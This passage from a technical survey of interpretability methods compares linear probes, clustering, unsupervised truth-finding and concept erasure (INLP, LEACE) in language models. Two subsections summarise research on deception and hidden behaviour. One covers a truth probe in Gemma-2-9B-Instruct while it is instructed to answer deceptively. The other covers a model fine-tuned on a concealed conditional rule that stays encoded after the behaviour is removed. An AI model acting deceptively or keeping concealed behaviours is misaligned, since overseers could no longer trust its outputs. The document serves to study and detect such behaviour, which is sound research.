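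Four of the larger models that Anand and colleagues studied were exceptions on one task, forming exactly five clusters, one for each of five distances between a keyword and a variable or function name. But when Anand and colleagues assigned each new pair of tokens to its nearest cluster, accuracy for the individual labels was only between 42% and 75%. Here too, complete separation of the training examples did not guarantee good predictions.

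They also report that fine-tuned models encode syntax less well than pre-trained ones, though the size of the effect varies a good deal. When the first token was a keyword and the second could be anything, accuracy averaged 71% across the five distances for the original CodeT5 and 62% for a version fine-tuned to summarise code. A larger CodeT5 model scored 64% both before and after reinforcement learning on code generation. Neither kind of training used the syntactic labels, so these results correspond to Zhou and Srikumar's experiment with unrelated tasks and do not test their main finding, that fine-tuning a model on labels moves them apart.

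For larger general-purpose models, the closest evidence comes from clustering without labels. After fine-tuning, Doimo and colleagues found four or five large answer clusters for four letters, which resembles the simpler arrangement that Zhou and Srikumar saw in small BERT models. These clusters are stronger evidence because the algorithm didn't use the labels. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, however, the fine-tuned models had fewer clusters than the original models, but their vectors varied in more directions within each cluster, and their adjusted Rand index was generally lower. Fewer clusters therefore don't always match the reference groups more closely.

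## Why do probes and clusters disagree?

A model can encode a property in a direction along which its vectors hardly vary. A probe can find that direction because it is trained with labels, whereas clustering without labels groups the vectors by whatever makes them differ most. The two methods can therefore produce opposite results even when each vector has only two numbers.

### Sentiment and website

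Suppose a large set of film reviews comes equally from two websites, and half of each site's reviews are positive. The model represents each review as a vector. The first number in the vector averages +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. The second number averages +5 for one website and −5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. Suppose also that fine-tuning on sentiment only multiplies the first number by ten.

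| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear probe for sentiment | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| Property that separates the best two k-means clusters | Website | Sentiment |
| AMI between these clusters and sentiment | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Silhouette of these clusters | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Silhouette of four clusters, one per combination | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Silhouette when the sentiment labels define two groups | 0.13 | 0.68 |

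If two equally large, normally distributed groups have averages of $-m$ and $+m$ and a standard deviation of $s$ within each, a threshold at zero classifies a share $\Phi(m/s)$ of the reviews correctly, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For sentiment, $m/s$ is 4 both before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning multiplies $m$ and $s$ by the same factor. Splitting the reviews into the two groups lowers the k-means objective by about $m^2$ per review. Before fine-tuning, this reduction is 25 for website and 1 for sentiment, so k-means separates the reviews by website. Afterwards it is 25 for website and 100 for sentiment, so k-means separates them by sentiment.

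A researcher who used only a probe would report that nothing had changed, while one who compared clusters with labels would report that the representation had begun to encode sentiment. A third, who saw only the silhouette score fall from 0.86 to 0.68, would conclude that the representation had become less organised. The score fell because the new clusters are wider relative to the gap between them, and each still contains two separate groups of reviews, one per website. If this researcher used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, that number would also change from two to four.

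Real probes are slightly more sensitive to scale than this one, because L2 regularisation penalises the large weight needed to read a property from a small coordinate. A strong fixed penalty can therefore make a property look harder to decode just because its coordinate is small.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, found a similar disagreement in a real before-and-after comparison. They continued BERT's pre-training on unlabelled text from several sources, including IMDb film reviews, and then trained sentiment probes on 100 to 1,000 labelled reviews. Average probe accuracy rose from 81.4% to 88.0%, and a score for how well hierarchical clusters matched the labels rose from 95.4% to 97.8%. They also computed the Davies–Bouldin index, a label-free score that compares the spread of clusters with the distance between them. The extra training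 changed this score only slightly, and often made it worse when there were few clusters. Ranking their models by this score gave a different order from ranking them by probe accuracy. A label-free score can get worse even as the same vectors become more useful for predicting sentiment.

### Twenty-eight emotions and two clusters

In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) applied probing and clustering to the same vectors. They asked seven instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to identify the emotion in 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. For each comment, they took the vector at the last position of the prompt, just before the model's answer.

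The k-means runs covered every number of clusters from 2 to 35. The silhouette score was highest at two clusters in all seven models, and those two clusters largely separated positive from negative emotions. Labeling one cluster positive and the other negative gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) between 78% and 84%. With 28 clusters, the AMI with the 28 labels peaked at only 0.171 to 0.213, depending on the model.

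The researchers then trained linear probes at the layer where the clusters had matched the 28 labels best. They measured macro-F1, which weights all labels equally:

| Labels | Macro-F1 of the probes across the seven models |
|---|---|
| 28 emotions, including neutral | 0.360–0.404 |
| 7 families of emotion | 0.514–0.556 |
| 4 kinds of sentiment | 0.623–0.654 |

A classifier that always answered "neutral" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.02 on the 28 labels. The probes score 0.4, so they clearly detect distinctions that the two main clusters do not reflect. But that score is still far from perfect, and the study does not compare the probes with a text-only classifier. Some emotions probably have telltale words, such as "thanks" for gratitude, that such a classifier could use. The clusters' AMI of 0.2 and the probes' macro-F1 of 0.4 are on different scales, so they cannot be compared directly.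 Computing the AMI between the probe's predictions and the labels would give a fairer comparison.

The clusters also contain more detail than their low AMI suggests. With 28 clusters, two comments with different emotions from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster 1.7 to 2.2 times as often as two comments with emotions from different families. The pattern held across nearby layers and different numbers of clusters, but was much less consistent when Iyer and colleagues used agglomerative clustering with cosine distance.

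The prompt also made a large difference. In Llama-3.2-1B, the peak AMI was 0.171 with the question about emotion and 0.106 with the comment alone. It was 0.045 when Iyer and colleagues kept the question but averaged over the comment's tokens. So these clusters partly reflect what the model is about to answer. They studied only instruction-tuned models and didn't compare them before and after fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning produced the coarse grouping.

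### How much of the representation does a property take up?

A probe can succeed whether the property dominates the vectors or makes up only a small part of them. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) studied this in vision models in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. They start from the fact that a linear probe can succeed even on untrained features.

Suppose each number in a vector is a randomly chosen non-linear function of the input, $\psi_{\omega}(x)$, and that a property $z(x)$ equals a weighted average over all the functions that could have been chosen:

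$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_{\omega}(x)\big].$$

With $d$ random functions, one can estimate this average from the sample, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a population:

$$\hat{z}(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x).$$

The estimate is a weighted sum of the features, which is what a linear probe computes. Its expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$, where $K$ is the largest value the functions can take and $R^2$ bounds the average squared weight. Enough random features will therefore make the error as small as one likes. But $R$ may be enormous for a property that depends on the input in a complicated way, so the result doesn't mean that sarcasm is easy to read from a random network of ordinary size.

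To test whether a property dominates, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the probe and predict the vector from the property. If $\hat{f}(z)$ is the best linear prediction of the vector $f$ and $\bar{f}$ is the average vector, then

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \hat{f}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \bar{f}\rVert^2}$$

is the share of the vectors' variance that the property accounts for. In the example with two websites, sentiment accounts for 4% of the variance before fine-tuning and 76% afterwards. This measure therefore registers the change that the probe missed.

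The researchers checked the method on a small network whose input depended on two hidden numbers. With 1,024 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from three versions of the network, but the reverse scores differed:

| Version of the network | Probe, $R^2$ | Reverse prediction, $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Trained to report the numbers | 1.00 | 0.78 |
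| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

They then tested DINOv3, a pre-trained vision model, on artificial scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. Linear probes predicted the positions from the model's 768 numbers with an average $R^2$ of 0.88, but the positions accounted for only 18% of the variance in those numbers, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. The maximum possible was below 100%, because 12 position values can account for no more variance than the top 12 principal components. In one of the two visual styles tested, DINOv3 reached 35% of this maximum and the untrained copy 5%.

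The untrained copy's score also depends heavily on the probe's settings. Its average probe $R^2$ was 0.33 with a fixed penalty on large weights and 0.66 when the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation. It scored below DINOv3 either way, so at this size random features do not explain the whole result.

Positions were easier to decode from the largest of three DINOv3 models than from the smallest (the probe's $R^2$ was 0.914, up from 0.855), but they accounted for less of the variance in its vectors (17%, down from 26%). If language models behave the same way, clusters will become a poorer guide to what a probe can decode as models grow. Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, although their measure would apply to them unchanged. However, the measure also gives a low score to a property encoded faithfully along a curve, or in a few rarely active directions.

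### Disagreement about layers and categories

The choice of method can also change where in a model a property seems to be. Gupta and colleagues compared their deep clustering method with a small supervised neural network on two kinds of grammatical category, parts of speech and types of phrase. They added BERT's layers one at a time, from the bottom up, and calculated

$$\frac{\sum_{l} l\,\Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l} \Delta^{(l)}},$$

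where $\Delta^{(l)}$ is the improvement from adding layer $l$. The result is the average layer at which the improvements occurred. It was higher for clustering than for the supervised probe on both tasks, in both English and multilingual BERT.

When tested on each layer of English BERT separately, the supervised probe did about equally well at all of them, while clustering did best in the middle layers and worse near the top. A probe can evidently read grammar from the upper layers, but grammar seems to be less prominent there. The two scores, F1 and a form of purity, are not directly comparable, so only the shapes of their curves across layers can be compared.

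Even the ranking of models can depend on the method. With supervision, English and multilingual BERT performed similarly on English grammar. But one version of deep clustering matched parts of speech with 72.7% accuracy on English BERT and 77.8% on multilingual BERT. The multilingual model probably scored higher because its vectors give grammar more weight relative to other properties, not because it knows more English grammar.

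Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, looked for a compromise between the two methods. They considered supervised probes too good at fitting weak features, and thought clustering tended to recover only the most dominant ones, such as word identity. Their method, latent subclass learning, gives the classifier a coarse label and lets it invent the finer categories. For example, it learns whether a phrase is a name or similar expression (a person, place, date and so on) but never which kind. The probability of a yes is

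$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}\Big),$$

where each of the $N = 32$ hidden classes has its own weights $W_i$. A high score for any one class is enough for a yes, and the class with the highest score becomes the phrase's cluster. Two extra terms in the loss encourage the classifier to use many classes and to assign each phrase clearly to one of them.

On BERT-large, they compared the resulting clusters with human categories, using an F1 score that rewards clusters for being both pure and complete:

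| | Kinds of name | Grammatical relations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the fine categories | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Latent subclasses | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Everything in one cluster | 0.23 | 0.11 |

A classifier that has to form its own categories therefore fails to separate much of what a supervised probe can. With ELMo, it put people in their own category, while with BERT it grouped them with countries and nationalities but clearly distinguished dates and organisations. With both models, it grouped numbers up to about seven with words like "first" and "second", and kept larger numbers apart.

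A match between the invented categories and familiar ones is stronger evidence than high probe accuracy, because the classifier had no labels for those distinctions. A poor match is harder to interpret, because the categories are partly a product of the method. Without the two extra terms, the F1 for kinds of name was 0.41, and with only the term that encourages many classes it was 0.27. Using both terms also lowered accuracy on the original yes-or-no question from 96% to 88%.

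### Searching for truth without labels

The disagreement matters in practice when nobody has reliable labels and researchers need an unsupervised method. For example, they may search for a direction that separates statements a model represents as true from those it represents as false, including statements that people can't check.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair of texts with opposite answers, such as a film review followed by "positive" and the same review followed by "negative". It standardises the vectors of the two kinds of text separately, which should remove the difference between the answer words themselves. It then trains a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimising

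$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if either probability is close to 0. The hope was that few properties other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach a loss of 0 by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. Let $h$ be 1 if a review mentions a dog and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one is always 0, so the loss is 0. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. That depends on which properties are prominent in the vectors.

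Their experiments made an irrelevant property prominent. They randomly appended "Banana" to half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half, then ran them through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Two-cluster k-means, a method based on the top principal component, and contrast-consistent search all predicted sentiment well without the added words, but fell to chance with them. K-means and the principal-component method predicted the added word instead, as did many runs of contrast-consistent search. The researchers also tried a more realistic distraction, in which a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review. The three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned T5 model, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

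*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B. A logistic regression trained with labels reached 94% accuracy, so the sentiment information was still there, but contrast-consistent search reached 53%. The random words play the same role here as the website in the example of the two websites.

The added word matters even though both texts in a pair end with the same one. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this is because a model also represents combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana", so the difference between the two texts depends slightly on the added word. Standardising over the whole data set subtracts only the average difference, which leaves one remainder for Banana pairs and the opposite remainder for Shed pairs.

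Their remedy, cluster normalisation, uses clustering to remove the distraction. It has three steps:

1. It averages the two vectors in each pair. This should cancel whatever distinguishes the true answer from the false one, but keep what the two texts share, such as the added word.
2. It clusters these averages with HDBSCAN, a density-based method that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. It standardises the vectors within each cluster before training the probe.

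In the example with two websites, subtracting each website's average would leave sentiment as the largest remaining difference, so k-means would find it. Clustering the averages of the pairs is an important precaution, because if the clusters had followed the true answers, the third step would have deleted the information about those answers.

| Mistral-7B, accuracy on sentiment | Random words | Alice's opinion |
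|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| The same, with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| The same, with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The remedy helped considerably in three of the four cases, but a gap to the supervised probe remained in all of them. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral-7B, only a few runs of contrast-consistent search matched Alice's opinion, though most no longer matched the sentiment.

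Cluster normalisation can't show whose idea of truth a probe has found. When the researchers introduced true-or-false questions as the work of a careful professor, the principal-component method's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.79, with or without normalisation. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with both prompts, so the information was equally decodable in each case, but the prompt changed how prominent it was.

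### What each combination of scores permits

A linear probe is much more likely to succeed where k-means fails than the reverse. The boundaries between k-means clusters are flat, so a linear classifier can reproduce them. If k-means finds one cluster per label and matches the labels almost perfectly, some linear classifier must do equally well. A linear probe that fails on the same vectors was probably trained with too few examples or too strong a regularization penalty.

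The argument doesn't hold when a label spans several clusters, as in the earlier example of sincere and sarcastic reviews. If those reviews formed four tight groups of equal size, four clusters would separate the labels perfectly, with an AMI of about 0.67, but a flat boundary could classify at most three of the four groups correctly.

In the table below, a probe score is high if it is well above the baselines on held-out texts, and a cluster score is high if the AMI between label-free clusters and the property is high. The table leaves out the silhouette score because that score doesn't involve the property. If fine-tuning moves a model from the second row to the first, the property has become more prominent, but the model may not have learned anything new about it.

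| Probe | Clusters | What one can conclude about this layer |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The property is decodable, and it is one of the main differences between the vectors under the chosen distance. |
| High | Low | The property is decodable, but other differences dominate the distances, or the number or shape of the clusters doesn't suit it. The low cluster score is no evidence that the information is missing. |
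| Low | High | The vectors are grouped by the property, so the information is present. Either each label covers several groups that no flat boundary can divide correctly, or something went wrong in training the probe. A small neural network or more examples should settle which. |
| Low | Low | Neither method detected the property. It may be in another layer or other tokens, or in a form that needs a non-linear probe, so its absence remains unproven. |

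## Does either method show that the model uses the information?

In the example of the two websites, the clusters followed the website before fine-tuning, and a probe could have predicted the website almost perfectly. But if the model's output layer computes its verdict on a film only from the first number, which encodes sentiment, changing the website would never change the verdict. The output depends on which directions the later parts of the network respond to, and neither probing nor clustering tests that. Besides Liang and colleagues' technical drawings, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) provides a real example, in which a linear probe could tell which of two events causes the other even though the models' yes-or-no answers failed to express it.

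### Properties that the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks trained on MultiNLI, the inference task described earlier, encode only what the task requires. They trained one network on only the 69,652 pairs of sentences whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help the network choose the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They then froze both networks and trained a small neural network to tell past from present in other sentences from their representations. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table shows the results for one of their networks, a BiLSTM, an older type than the transformers behind BERT and Llama.

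| Property | Probe accuracy when the property varied in training (%) | Probe accuracy when it never varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the networks encoded all three properties, and did so about equally well whether or not the task could use them. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors used at the start of training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. A fine-tuned language model gets far more from pre-training than these networks did, so a property that a probe finds after fine-tuning may be left over from pre-training.

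Networks can also encode irrelevant information without any pre-training. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues had networks judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance. The probes did worse on smaller networks, although those networks did the task equally well, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

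### Removing what a probe found

These experiments show that a model can encode a property without needing it, but they don't show whether a particular model uses a particular property. To test this, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposes removing the property from the vectors and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

A linear probe with weights $w$ scores a vector $h$ by $w \cdot h$. Subtracting the part of the vector that lies along $w$ makes this score zero for every text:

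$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Suppose a sentiment probe has the weights (1, 1), and the model represents a positive review as (3, 1) and a negative one as (−1, −3). Their scores are 4 and −4. The formula subtracts (2, 2) from the first vector and adds (2, 2) to the second, so both become (1, −1), and no classifier can tell them apart.

Removing one direction from real vectors is rarely enough, because other directions also partly predict the property. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a new probe on the changed vectors, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

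Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Removing any directions from a vector could lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The input included the word BERT had to predict, which is why its original accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
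|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Kind of name | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Probes predicted phrase boundaries far better than the 59% expected from guessing, but removing the boundary information did no harm. The first row is weak evidence, because the removal took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did almost as much damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was practically unrelated to the damage from removal, although six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

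The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the final step, from the last layer to the predicted word. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.71% to 56.19%, and removing it from a middle layer lowered accuracy more. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries earlier in its computation.

Unchanged behaviour is also weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property, because INLP removes only what a linear probe can find. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. A language model's later layers are also non-linear, so they could recover the property in the same way. Elazar and colleagues saw this when they removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers. In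 the layers that followed, new probes were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

### When removal destroys the wrong thing

A change in behaviour can also be misleading. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may rely on correlated properties even when the target property alone would give perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages those correlated properties.

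Suppose we want to remove genre from the vectors of film reviews, and most horror films got bad reviews while most comedies got good ones. The first number in each vector encodes sentiment and the second encodes genre:

| Reviews | Share | Original vector | After removing the probe's direction | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, horror | 45% | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| Positive, comedy | 45% | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
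| Positive, horror | 5% | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (1.8, 1.8) |
| Negative, comedy | 5% | (−1, −3) | (−2, −2) | (−1.8, −1.8) |

The second number alone separates the genres perfectly, with the nearest reviews at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But a support vector machine, the kind of probe that Elazar and colleagues used, finds the boundary with the widest margin. Its weights here are (−½, ½). Giving sentiment as much weight as genre increases the distance to 1.41.

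A sentiment classifier that uses only the first number ignores genre and classifies every original review correctly. After the removal, it can only guess on 90% of the reviews, and its accuracy drops to about 55%. A researcher would wrongly conclude from this drop that the classifier had relied on genre.

The random control wouldn't reveal the mistake in a real model, because removing a few random directions out of hundreds would probably have little effect on the sentiment information. In their second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels of the removed property, retrained the layers after the removal and checked whether performance recovered. This control also fails in my example, because a classifier given the genre can learn to call the reviews at (0, 0) negative if they are about horror films and positive if they are about comedies, which is right every time.

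Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem in fine-tuned RoBERTa models. They trained classifiers on data in which a property never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then removed the property with INLP. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the removed property was the presence of negation words. Its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property, which seems to me the most useful check available.

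### What later erasure methods solve

*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated training of probes with a formula. The formula is based on a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average vector. One direction is easy to prove. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average vector. If all classes have the same average vector, the classifier has a single output for that vector, and guessing that output every time does at least as well as the classifier.

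Many changes to the vectors would make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear one that moves the vectors least. For a property with two labels, the formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c,$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors and $c$ the covariance between the vectors and the label. In the example, $c$ is (−0.8, 1.2), and the formula subtracts this from every horror review and adds it to every comedy. The sentiment classifier still gets every review right.

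However, LEACE doesn't remove the problem of correlated properties. The classifier's scores for 90% of the reviews have shrunk from 1 to 0.2 in absolute value, so a little noise in the vectors would cause many mistakes. This is unavoidable if sentiment predicts genre, because making genre unpredictable requires removing the average difference in sentiment between genres. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant called SPLINCE, which also keeps the covariance between the vectors and the main task's labels unchanged. The paper also points out that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the averages are equal. In the example, a newly trained logistic regression would learn nothing about genre after LEACE, but ranking the reviews by their first number, from lowest to highest, would still give an AUROC of 0.81 for horror.

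The gain in precision is still large. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), is a simpler method that removes the directions between class averages. The table gives word accuracy after each removal, with accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy before any removal was 94.12%.

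| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

Removing dependency information with INLP seemed to lower BERT's word-prediction score by 85 points, but random removal lowered it even more. The drop was only 7 points with LEACE, and random removal had almost no effect. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical information to predict words, but much less than the INLP figures suggest.

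LEACE removes so little that researchers can apply it at every layer in turn, which prevents later layers from recovering the property in linear form. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information this way in seven Llama and Pythia models. The loss of the 7-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method used.

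### Which parts of a probe's direction matter?

A probe's direction can also combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model true and false statements and told it to answer deceptively. They then split its vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

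Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The shared features' larger effect is unsurprising, since the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The more important result is that the features most closely aligned with the probe had so little effect. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the difference was smaller, with the shared features changing 10.5% of answers and the probe-only features 5.9%.

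### Change and importance in fine-tuned models

None of these removal experiments compared a model before and after fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues made that comparison in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two data sets per task, and asked whether the layers that changed most also mattered most for the task.

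They measured change in three ways. One was to compare how each attention head distributed its weight over the tokens before and after fine-tuning. Another was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between tokens in two sets of vectors and is 1 if the pattern is unchanged. The usual linear form of CKA ignores rotation, so it would be 1 for the quarter turn that made a transferred probe useless in the earlier example. Measured by CKA, the representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

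The third measure, which Li and colleagues call probing, is the logit lens. It applies the model's own output layer to an earlier layer's vectors and checks whether the resulting prediction is correct, without training a classifier. After fine-tuning, these predictions improved mainly in the later layers. Li and colleagues infer from the poor predictions in the early layers that those layers contain little information about the task. That doesn't follow, because the information may be there in a form that a trained probe could decode but the output layer can't.

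To find out which parts of the model mattered, they used edge attribution patching. It treats the model as a network of connections between components such as attention heads, and estimates what would happen to the answer if one connection carried the signal from a corrupted text. For sentiment, they corrupted a review by masking its most telling words. The importance of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

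$$S_{u \to v} = \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_x \big[ \nabla_{a_v} L(x) \cdot \big(a_v(x) - a_v(x')\big) \big] \Big|,$$

where $a_v(x)$ is the input to $v$ for the original text, $a_v(x')$ is its value when $u$ receives the corrupted text, and $L$ is the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one. The gradient estimates how much the lead would change, which saves running the model separately for every connection. Li and colleagues then checked the estimate by actually replacing the signals in the 400 highest-ranked connections. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The method therefore found connections that mattered more than most, though random ones were far from harmless.

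The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the ones that had changed most. Li and colleagues infer this mismatch from plots of the layers and give no correlation coefficient. One possible explanation is that edge attribution patching measures what a component contributes to the fine-tuned model, not what its change contributed. A layer that already performed the necessary computation before fine-tuning would be important without changing. Conversely, a late layer's vectors can change a great deal just because they include the accumulated changes of all the layers below.

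Even with these reservations, the study is a good reason not to assume that the model does its new task in the layer where the vectors shift most or where a probe's accuracy rises most.

### A rule known in advance

Like Luo and colleagues' artificial language, the task in *An experiment on hidden cognition*, a forum post, has a known structure, because the author trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on an explicit rule. Each prompt listed facts about a user and asked for a short explanation of some topic. The model had to include the word "surprise" or a related word if the user met the following conditions:

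| User | Condition for "surprise" |
|---|---|
| Man, employed | Has a doctorate |
| Man, not employed | Is married |
| Woman, premium user | Has a secure connection |
| Woman, not a premium user | Is not 45 years old |

Before fine-tuning, a linear probe was 74% accurate at predicting whether the conditions were met. By my calculation, gender alone would give about 65%, so the model didn't need to represent the rule for the probe to reach 74%. After fine-tuning with LoRA on 100,000 examples, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time, and the probe was 100% accurate from layer 13. Because the effect of each fact depends on the others, a linear probe could hardly reach that accuracy from the separate facts, so the model must have combined them.

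The author then trained the model to give normal explanations to everyone. The behaviour disappeared after about 200 examples, but new probes still reached about 90%. This is another case where a representation remained after the behaviour that used it had disappeared.

The author knew the rule but could not tell how the model applied it. The author also trained probes for individual facts and branches of the rule, but found the results "messy and uninformative". This was partly because the original model already encoded facts such as gender perfectly, so finding them after fine-tuning shows nothing about their role. The author suggests that made-up attributes would have been better.

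The post includes no interventions on the model's vectors, but the rule would make such interventions unusually easy to interpret. One could replace the part of the vector that encodes education with the corresponding part from another prompt. If the model follows the rule step by step, this should change its behaviour only towards employed men. Probes alone can't distinguish such a model from one that reaches the same answers in a different way.

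### What would an intervention on clusters require?

A model receives no cluster numbers, only vectors, so it can "use" a cluster only by responding to the directions that set it apart from others. To test this, a researcher could move a vector from cluster A to cluster B by adding the difference between their centres,

$$h' = h + (\mu_B - \mu_A),$$

and let the model continue from there. If the output changes to what is typical of cluster B, and a random shift of the same length has no such effect, the model responds to the difference between the clusters. In the example of the two websites, moving a review to the other website's cluster would leave the verdict on the film unchanged before fine-tuning. Afterwards, when the clusters follow sentiment, moving it would reverse the verdict.

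Real clusters would be harder to work with. The difference between two centres includes every property in which the clusters differ, so a researcher could not tell from a change in output which property mattered. A ring-shaped cluster has no points near its centre, so a vector moved towards the centre may be unlike any the model normally computes. A researcher could instead erase the clusters by applying LEACE with the cluster numbers as labels, but a change in output could still come from the loss of correlated properties.

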